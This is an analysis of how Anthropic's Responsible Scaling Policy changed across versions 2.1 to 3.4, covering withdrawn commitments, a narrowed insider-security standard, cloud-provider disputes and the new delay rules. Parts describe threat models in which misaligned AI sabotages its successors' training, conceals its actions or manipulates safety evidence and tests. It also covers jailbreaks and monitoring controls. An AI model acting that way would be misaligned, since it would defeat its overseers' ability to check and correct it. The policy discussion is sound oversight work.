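On its policy page, Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 "minor updates" and listed the new weapons threshold, the split in the AI research threshold, and a "general commitment to reevaluate our Capability Thresholds" whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did not mention there that this commitment replaced an older one. In the changelog on the last page of the policy, Anthropic stated the new commitment and the removal of the old one, and gave its reason.

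Readers of the web summary would have learned that Anthropic had added a commitment but would have had no reason to suspect that it had removed one. Samin had noticed this, and his observation was still accurate after his retraction. He also noted that the change was not announced on the forums where people had discussed earlier revisions.

The changelog was also easy to miss. Anthropic produced two copies of version 2.1. The table of contents lists the changelog in one copy but not in the other, which has updated page numbers. The table of contents in version 2.2 also omits it, so someone who checked only that page, as Samin did, would not have known there was a changelog.

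Lovely corrected his article on this point after publication. Obsolete now says that the version history does not explicitly highlight the change, but that a redline linked from the same page discusses it. That may have been the redline for version 2.2, since Anthropic's page had none for version 2.1 as of May 2026. A commenter on the article asked Lovely to add that the removal was in the changelog and that Anthropic had replaced the old promise with a new one.

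Anthropic had met its own disclosure rule, which required it to record differences between versions in a changelog. "Quietly" is still a fair description, because the summary it chose to write for people who would not read the full policy left out the part of the update that critics were most likely to object to.

Lovely was more concerned about what a commitment means if Anthropic can withdraw it with so little scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that the company could update its policy "at any time," and pointed out that updates require board approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely questioned how strong a check this was. Time magazine had reported that the trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but the company's website listed only four directors.

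Anthropic had never presented the policy as permanent. In version 1.0, it called the policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time." Some readers took this to mean the policy was the company's best current plan, which it was free to improve. Others thought Anthropic should not have used the word "commit" if it meant a plan. Lovely thought the change was minor compared with what other AI companies had recently done, and objected mainly to the precedent. He accepted that companies should update their policies, but wanted them to distinguish clarifying a detail from withdrawing a commitment.

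### Would the promise have applied to Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Obsolete) because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Version 1.0 defined an "ASL-3 model" as one whose abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. A defender of the company could argue that if nobody had shown that Claude Opus 4 had such abilities, Anthropic had not yet reached ASL-3 and its promise was not yet due.

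But Anthropic had tied the deadline to when "ASL-3 evaluations are triggered," and it designed those tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. A model could therefore trigger the deadline without crossing the ASL-3 threshold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that someone could try to make "something like COVID" with Claude Opus 4's help and that the company's modeling suggested this might be possible. A concern that serious might well have met the 2023 standard, though this is hard to confirm without the original weapons tests. Version 1.0 also had a separate trigger for autonomy, which Anthropic removed in 2024. The company's decision about weapons therefore does not settle whether Claude Opus 4 would have met the autonomy trigger.

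Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic had the same duties when it called the protections precautionary as when a model had clearly crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It still had to check whether the model needed ASL-4, and it did.

The better defense is that the promise was no longer in force. If the ASL-3 tests first triggered after March 31, Anthropic had already withdrawn it. If they triggered earlier, version 2.0 applied, which no longer set an explicit deadline for ASL-4 tests during training. Anthropic probably broke no rule that applied at the time, but it withdrew the promise shortly before it was likely to matter.

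### Was Anthropic's reason a good one?

Anthropic said the old approach added needless complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." Its own thresholds support this, since a model that reaches AI R&D-4 needs ASL-3 security but not necessarily the ASL-3 deployment safeguards. A model might also automate AI research well before it could help a state's weapons program, or the reverse, and it would then be unclear which tests belonged to the "next level." By version 3.4, Anthropic had moved its notes on ASLs to an appendix.

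This is a good reason to stop grouping tests by level, but Anthropic could still have written them early by promising to define the tests for each threshold before a model reached the threshold below it. For weapons, CBRN-4 clearly follows CBRN-3, so the old promise would have worked with almost no change.

Writing a test early is especially useful when a company judges its own models. Once Anthropic has a finished model and a launch date, it has an incentive to choose tests the model will pass or to interpret an unclear result favorably. Setting the test months earlier makes this harder. But an early test may measure the wrong thing, as Anthropic had found with its first autonomy tasks.

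The AI R&D-4 threshold later proved hard to assess. In February 2026, more than ten months after introducing it, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like." To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. An earlier deadline might have pushed Anthropic to develop a more objective test, or it might only have made clear sooner that no one knew how to develop one.

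## Did Anthropic lower its security standard before releasing Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic lowered its ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It rewrote a footnote in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, so that the standard no longer required protecting model weights from theft by as many employees. Anthropic's actual defenses may have stayed the same. Critics asked whether those defenses had met the old requirement, and later whether they met the new one.

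### Who moved out of scope

Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." As in version 2.0, these attackers included criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees.

The standard covered neither state programs that specifically target Anthropic nor about ten unusually capable non-state groups. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous. For example, a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that mainly helps beginners.

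The footnote qualified the words "internal employees." In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning very capable employees working for a government. In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excluded every insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. This can include a new engineer with no knowledge of security. Insiders with neither kind of access are basic, even if they are expert hackers.

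| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with no access to the relevant systems, acting for money | Covered | Covered |
| Researcher who can request temporary access, acting for money | Covered | Not covered |
| Engineer with permanent access, acting out of a grudge | Covered | Not covered |
| Recruiter with no access, working for a foreign government | Unclear | Not covered |
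| Highly capable engineer with access, working for a foreign government | Not covered | Not covered |

The fourth case is unclear because the old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated agents of a state, but the main text already excluded state programs that target Anthropic through "insider compromise." So the exclusion of state agents may have changed little. The larger change concerned employees who have access to the weights and act for their own reasons.

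Anthropic did not say how many people this was, referring in the changelog only to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft." It also did not define "systems that process model weights," which could mean a few tightly controlled servers or most of the computers researchers use to run experiments.

Anthropic was more open about this change than about dropping its ASL-4 promise six weeks earlier. On its updates page, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision," but it stated both the old and new exclusions and published a redline. Readers of the web summary could see that the standard now covered fewer people, though not how many fewer.

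### Greenblatt's objection

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections on May 22, the day it released Claude Opus 4. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the new footnote in a post on X and LessWrong. He welcomed the protections but argued that a company should not lower a safety requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. A company sets a standard in advance to decide what a danger requires before it has a product waiting to launch. It loses much of that benefit if it can relax the standard at launch.

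Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, since otherwise it had little reason to change the wording. The policy required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security or equivalent interim measures once it could no longer rule out that a model needed that security. If Anthropic reached that point before May 14 with security that met only the new wording, it had broken its policy.

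He also listed ways Anthropic could have complied. It might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. It might have found a gap in a late security assessment and covered it with temporary measures until it changed the policy. Or it might have concluded only after May 14 that the model needed ASL-3 protection. Greenblatt hoped the last explanation was wrong, because it would mean Anthropic had decided this about a week before release.

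Anthropic's account does not make clear when the stronger protections became required. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published with the model, the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. A defender could say that no deadline had passed by May 14 because the protections were precautionary. But in the announcement, Anthropic described ASL-3 protections as required whenever it had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below the thresholds. By that description, they became required once testing left the question open, and Anthropic gave no date for that.

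A more ordinary explanation is that preparing the report, which required staff to explain how their security met each part of the standard, led them to notice that the old wording covered people they had never planned to stop. This seems plausible and involves no attempt to deceive anyone, but it would still mean that the planned security fell short of the policy as written.

The timing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expected trouble meeting the old standard, but it does not show that the company ever broke it. Greenblatt did not think somewhat weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a serious danger, and he considered other companies' commitments worse. He was mainly concerned that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust, which would matter more as models became more dangerous.

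### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic argued in the changelog that the dangers at this level did not justify protection against sophisticated insiders. It gave separate reasons for weapons and for AI research.

On weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's protections, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to significantly affect the risk.

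A jailbreak is easier to spread than a stolen model, which needs expensive hardware to run, but a company can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it and cannot take back a stolen copy. Anthropic's May report said that stolen weights would give an attacker "persistent and unfettered access," and that its main scenarios for weapons involved long, repeated interactions with a model. Greenblatt added that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and then lose control of it, so that it reached people the thief never had in mind.

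The argument about small numbers depends on how many employees have access, which Anthropic did not publish. If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 0.5 percent with 50 employees and about 5 percent with 500. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, but the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people, and a single theft is enough to release the model.

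Anthropic's reason about AI research is harder to accept. It said the dangers from a model able to replace an entry-level researcher generally involved the model sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on theft. Yet security was the only ASL-3 standard the policy required at that threshold, AI R&D-4. It is unclear why Anthropic had chosen a standard against theft as the main safeguard if theft was not the main danger.

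Greenblatt thought theft did matter here, because a less careful or hostile developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. He also pointed out that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model below the thresholds for ASL-4 security, which might include models far more capable than Claude Opus 4. He had some sympathy for Anthropic's reasoning about weapons and much less for its reasoning about AI research.

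### Would the same reasons have held in 2023?

Anthropic mostly did lower its standard, at least for weapons. When it wrote version 1.0, it already knew about both jailbreaks and theft, and it required protection against both, including maximum response times for jailbreaks. The policy's first example of the danger of merely possessing a powerful model was one that "could enable the production of weapons of mass destruction if stolen." Anthropic was also smaller then, so presumably even fewer employees could have taken the weights.

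One part of the argument depends on later changes. The 2023 weapons threshold included models that raised the risk by "enabling new methods of attack," and a single skilled thief could be very dangerous with such a model. The October 2024 threshold was narrower and concerned help for beginners, so the number of users mattered more and the individual thief mattered less. The reason about AI research could not have applied in 2023, because there was no AI research threshold then.

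When Anthropic rewrote the security standard in October 2024, it already had both thresholds and could have made every argument it made in May 2025, but it kept most insiders in scope. It revised the policy again in March 2025 without changing the footnote. In the changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic mentioned no new evidence about insiders. Its reasons may justify the exclusion, but they do not explain why Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

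### What security did Anthropic put in place?

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, many of them standard practice at companies that take security seriously. Employees could run only approved software on company devices, and sensitive changes to code needed additional review. Two of the controls dealt more directly with the theft of model weights.

The first was two-party control. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person. The permission expired automatically. This made theft harder for the researcher in the table who can request temporary access, even though version 2.2 had just moved that researcher out of scope. Anthropic still had measures against sophisticated insiders, but it no longer had to show that they were enough to stop them.

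The second limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a thief has to move a lot of data. If, hypothetically, the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected that they would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

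Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could stop criminal hackers without being able to stop its own employees, because hackers often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Two-party control helps here, because one stolen account is less likely to be enough. The standard also still covered criminal groups, so the new footnote did not excuse Anthropic from stopping an outsider who used an employee's credentials.

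Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles. This was just inside the range it had expected the standard to require and lower than its figure from a year earlier, though it may have calculated the two figures differently. The company had also commissioned outside audits of its early designs, which it said produced important suggestions for improvement. It still needed to reduce exceptions to its controls, and its announcement named "more sophisticated insider threats" as an area for further improvement.

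### Were employees of cloud providers insiders?

The wording of the footnote caused a second dispute in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic could not protect its weights better than the companies that host them. Anthropic runs Claude in many Amazon and Google data centers, and had just announced that it would also run it through Microsoft.

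Habryka's argument had three steps:

- The standard required protection against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
- If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the theft, its team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude.
- With that access, a competent team could extract the weights. Anthropic had itself described the protections needed to prevent this, and most were not yet standard in data centers.

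He thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at roughly 6 percent. He also did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and thought its security commitments had been unrealistically ambitious from the start. He objected that the company was not doing what it had promised.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, without exception. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. The May report partly supports him, because Anthropic said in it that outside partners had to implement equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats. But that requirement does not show that the controls would work against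 a partner's own leadership.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said instead that the May 14 change had put the threat out of scope. According to Habryka, Clinton later took the same position in a brief email. This position treated people at the cloud companies as "insiders," and Karnofsky cited a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported this reading. Habryka replied that he had asked between 5 and 15 people about the policy, and all of them took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100.

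The text supports Habryka on this point. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees," so it is hard to read as an exemption for executives at Google. Anthropic dealt with partners in a separate requirement to document how models in their data centers would meet the same criteria.

Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and that he was not sure why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such authorization. His reading exempts fewer people than the literal wording. It would not exempt a data center technician who can touch a machine but lacks permission to see what is on it, so Anthropic would have to be highly protected against that technician as well.

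Habryka thought this put Anthropic in violation again. Karnofsky had the impression that the company had the necessary protection, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its own staff cannot access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that attackers with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

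The two sides did not settle the dispute. To do so, they would have needed to agree on who counted as an insider, and then they would have needed evidence about security inside the data centers. Under version 2.2, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer could resolve an unintended ambiguity, and Anthropic would aim to clarify it in the next update. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision. The policy also required plans for security audits, whose findings would go to Anthropic's management, but it did not require Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic next revised the policy in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole document as version 3.0 and proposed new security levels.

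## What did version 3.0 remove, and what replaced it?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the policy's central rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels." Version 3.0 instead divides safeguards into two groups. Anthropic plans to put some in place whatever other companies do. It recommends the others to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" them alone.

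Anthropic's main reason was that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. GovAI points out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold,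 since that could require costly safeguards or a pause.

### The rules for stopping

Version 2.2 still contained the October 2024 procedure for models whose ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, with withdrawal or deletion as the last resort. Anthropic would also monitor any new model during training and pause if it became as capable as the model the company could not yet secure. The company had promised to run exercises to prepare staff for a pause.

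Version 3.0 has no such procedure. Anthropic may still pause, but it promises a delay in only two competitive situations. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to provide the safeguards it still commits to unilaterally.

Anthropic also dropped its general rule that unclear test results led to stronger safeguards, which had put the burden of proof on the company. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the automated R&D threshold when Anthropic "determine[s]" that it has the necessary ability, so an unclear result need not have any consequence. GovAI does not list this change, but it could matter a great deal if test results stay as ambiguous as Anthropic says they are.

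Version 3.0 also removed the fixed testing schedule. Anthropic must instead publish test results in regular Risk Reports, and it says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous.

### Reading the new table

Version 3.0 centers on a table with a row for each dangerous ability or use. Separate columns list Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

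The recommendations no longer list controls for each AI Safety Level (ASL). They now ask a developer to make a "strong argument" that a given catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic said that lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid," and it now uses ASLs only to describe protections that already exist. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

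A footnote describes the table's column of company plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, "not as indicating any separate or additional plans." Each "we will" in the table is therefore only as firm as the document it comes from. Several entries come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic can change.

### Chemical and biological weapons

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, version 2.2 required the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. Anthropic still undertakes to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. These include:

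- classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used
- controls on which trusted users can work without the filters
- rewards for people who report jailbreaks, along with the company's own attempts to find them
- the security controls that it introduced with Claude Opus 4

Version 3.0 recommends that all AI developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using a model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

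Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, as GovAI emphasizes, but it changed what it promised about them. The old standard required a result, such as strong protection against most would-be thieves, and executives had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic now promises to keep the measures at least as robust as before. If attackers improve and the same measures stop working, Anthropic would fail the old standard but could still meet the new one. Anthropic (2026) draws this distinction in its Roadmap, saying that it can maintain the rigor of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness."

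The next threshold in version 2.2 was CBRN-4, at which Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards that it had not yet described. Version 3.0 replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for novel weapons, which version 3.3 later redefined. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying ways someone could develop such a weapon, and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them.

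Stronger protections are now a recommendation. Anthropic thinks developers should make it unlikely that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers could reliably jailbreak a model or misuse stolen weights. It says this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4," the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, which would protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers. GovAI equates SL4 with the earlier policy's ASL-4 security.

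To show how hard such requirements are to meet, Anthropic quoted RAND's view that SL5, the highest level, is "currently not possible." This only partly supports the change. Version 2.2 set ASL-4 security as a minimum for its most advanced AI research threshold and warned that more might be necessary, so Anthropic could eventually have faced a requirement it could not meet. But Anthropic turned SL4, not SL5, into a recommendation, and for SL4 it has to rely on its broader argument that a company acting alone would fall behind.

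Version 3.0 also covers fewer kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with the large-scale cyberattacks that version 2.2 had kept under assessment, and the policy doesn't explain why. GovAI suggests that the company may no longer think these risks are likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic also raised its threshold for a catastrophe. Version 3.0 cites "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, which go well beyond the scale of damage in the 2023 definition. Anthropic is still working to address cyberattacks, since one of its Roadmap goals is to automate investigations of them.

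### Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings

Version 3.0 added a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities," which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings." The threshold applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that can access sensitive assets and has some ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. Such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

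Version 2.2 had no separate threshold for this. The closest requirement was the written case on misaligned goals, due once a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic now commits to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that developers go further and argue convincingly that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, a developer might argue only that its model lacks the ability. As models improve, it would probably need to limit what the models can access, monitor how staff use them, and collect evidence that they do not tend to deceive people.

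The new threshold is stricter in one way. It depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do, so it can apply long before a model can replace a researcher. But Anthropic's duty at the threshold is weaker, because it now has to report the risk, whereas before it had to show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation here too, though it warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

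### Automated research

In version 3.0, Anthropic kept only the higher of version 2.2's two AI research thresholds, AI R&D-5, which had required at least ASL-4 security. A model still reached this threshold if it could compress two years of progress into one, but Anthropic has since reworded the definition. A model that can replace junior researchers without doubling the pace of progress no longer triggers a separate requirement, although the sabotage threshold may cover it.

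At the new threshold, Anthropic undertakes to do five things:

- complete ambitious research projects on defending its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models
- assess its models' behavior systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
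- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programs combined
- publish the results in Risk Reports

None of these requires Anthropic to reach a particular level of security. If Anthropic completed its research projects and found that it still could not keep a state from stealing the weights, version 3.0 would not require it to stop.

The industry-wide recommendations for automated research are much more demanding. A developer should argue convincingly that no one who uses or steals its models will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. It should make the same argument about its own employees, including those with the most access, and about the models themselves. Because AI might by then be doing much of the research behind the safety case, the developer should also consider whether models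 have manipulated the evidence.

Nine months after giving itself an exemption for sophisticated insiders, Anthropic now recommends employee controls that would restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO." These controls are stricter than any insider protection it had required of itself, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone.

### When does Anthropic still promise to delay?

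Appendix A of version 3.0 contains Anthropic's commitments related to competitors. Its two promises of delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the automated R&D threshold.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has made a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

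Anthropic also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection before it goes ahead.

The remaining scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling," covers individual safeguard improvements and applies regardless of how capable the model is. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

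The table below applies these rules to some possible cases, assuming in each that Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument for safety.

| Situation | Does version 3.0 promise a delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's model is highly capable, and clearly no competitor is close | Yes, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Two competitors also have highly capable models, and both have strong safety measures | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
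| Two competitors also have highly capable models, and only one has strong safety measures | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are or how careful they are being | No, unless its best judgment is that one of the two promises applies |
| Anthropic's model can help design novel biological weapons but is not highly capable at research | No |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead. Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because competitors keep much of their work secret and Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether a scenario applies.

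As the last case in the table shows, a model could pass the novel weapons threshold without being covered by either promise. Anthropic defined "highly capable" in terms of research in general, including weapons development, but for now it tests only for AI research.

Version 2.2 still contained the footnote about careless competitors, so GovAI describes version 3.0 as changing Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards, which it could lower because of its competitors. It now starts with a lower level and promises more only if its competitors are careful or far behind. The starting point matters most when the facts are unclear, because Anthropic previously had to decide to relax its safeguards and now has to find evidence that it must strengthen them.

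In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it was free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. By version 3.4, it said it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but neither statement requires it to pause.

### How do the graded goals work?

Version 3.0 replaces some of the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic must publish goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and public policy. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must report whether it meets each goal and set new goals as it meets them. It may revise the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it cannot meet them.

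*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed and altered goals, marks the company's jailbreak-finding goal as complete on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with participants in its reward programs on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. The goal had a clear test, and Anthropic published enough numbers for readers to see why it thought it had passed.

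Other goals were harder to judge:

- **Extreme security.** Anthropic planned to list the components of a highly secure research environment, and estimate their costs, by May 15. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to September 30 so that staff could work on other security improvements. It later wrote that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project but had not focused on physical security.
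- **Data retention.** Staff finished a report on how long to keep customers' data three days early. Anthropic then decided not to set a further goal, because it thought other internal processes would be enough to keep the work moving.
- **Claude's constitution.** This goal covered checks that Anthropic's training and models follow its published principles for Claude. Anthropic retired it on October 19, 18 days after the target date. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and had stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

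Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. Dropping a check that finds nothing new may free staff for more useful work, and the public log makes a delay or retreat much easier to notice than in earlier revisions. But under version 2.2, Anthropic was supposed to stop training or deployment if it lacked a required safeguard, while under version 3.0 it has to explain itself if it misses a Roadmap goal.

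GovAI thinks the Roadmap is valuable because the old ASL-4 standards were never clearly defined, while the new goals are concrete enough to track. It also thinks Anthropic could have made firmer promises with little downside, such as a minimum staff or budget for the goals.

### What must a Risk Report contain?

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. These include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

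For each danger, Anthropic must give its evidence, describe its safeguards and assess the risk that remains. It must also say whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own industry-wide recommendations, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. In the next report, Anthropic must disclose any significant changes to the safeguards and any missed Roadmap goals.

Under these rules, the public learns more about internal models than it did under version 2.2. Anthropic previously expected to share test details with the US government, not the public, if it kept a powerful model internal. Under version 3.0, it must publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant additional risks. GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way.

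However, the reports are less closely tied to model release decisions. Executives used to share their reports with the board and the LTBT before going ahead, but they now normally share a Risk Report after approving it. Anthropic does not have to prepare a new Risk Report for each release, but it must publish a discussion of the risks when it deploys a significantly more capable model.

Stricter rules apply when Anthropic uses its competitors' actions to justify proceeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI from all companies creates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would be 4.9 percent without Anthropic's model. Anthropic could argue that its own contribution, or "marginal risk," is small even though the total is alarming. If it decides to proceed partly on this basis, it must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing,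 and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report, which gives the trust a veto. But the executives who want to proceed would probably be the first to judge how large a role the argument plays. The board could also remove the veto by amending the policy, which requires consulting the trust but not getting its agreement.

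### When must outsiders review a Risk Report?

Version 3.0 requires an external review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. A report counts as significantly redacted if the missing material prevents readers from meaningfully judging its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the LTBT can each make that finding. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was already running pilots.

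The table of safeguards makes the review requirement look broader, because it lists Risk Reports on automated research as "subject to external review" without mentioning redactions. That column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

When a review is required, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers need experience testing for dangerous abilities. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. Anthropic can withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and may criticize the company as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

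The timing of the reviews is weaker, because Anthropic could act before anyone outside has responded. It sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. However, it says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

GovAI concluded that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework," because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic addressed part of this criticism in version 3.2, which allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed employees' access to unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted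 copy.

### Changes from version 2.2 to version 3.0

| Change | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in two competitive situations |
| Removed | A model counts as crossing a threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise | No general rule for unclear results |
| Removed | Full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months | Test results in regular Risk Reports |
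| Removed | Notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No equivalent promise |
| Removed | Radiological and nuclear weapons covered, and cyberattacks under assessment | Not covered |
| Weakened | ASL-3 safeguards must achieve a stated level of protection | Safeguards must stay at least as robust as before |
| Weakened | ASL-4 safeguards expected for advanced weapons abilities | ASL-3 protections for more uses, with security near SL4 recommended |
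| Weakened | At least ASL-4 security for AI that dramatically accelerates research | Security research projects, with security near SL4 recommended |
| Weakened | Written case on misaligned goals once AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Risk described in Risk Reports, with a strong argument recommended |
| Weakened | Board and LTBT see the reports before deployment | They normally see Risk Reports after executives approve them |
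| Kept | Responsible Scaling Officer, protected reporting of violations, and a yearly outside review of procedure | Same, with more ways to report violations |
| Kept | Board approves policy changes after consulting the LTBT | Same |
| Added | No separate threshold for sabotage by AI | Sabotage threshold |
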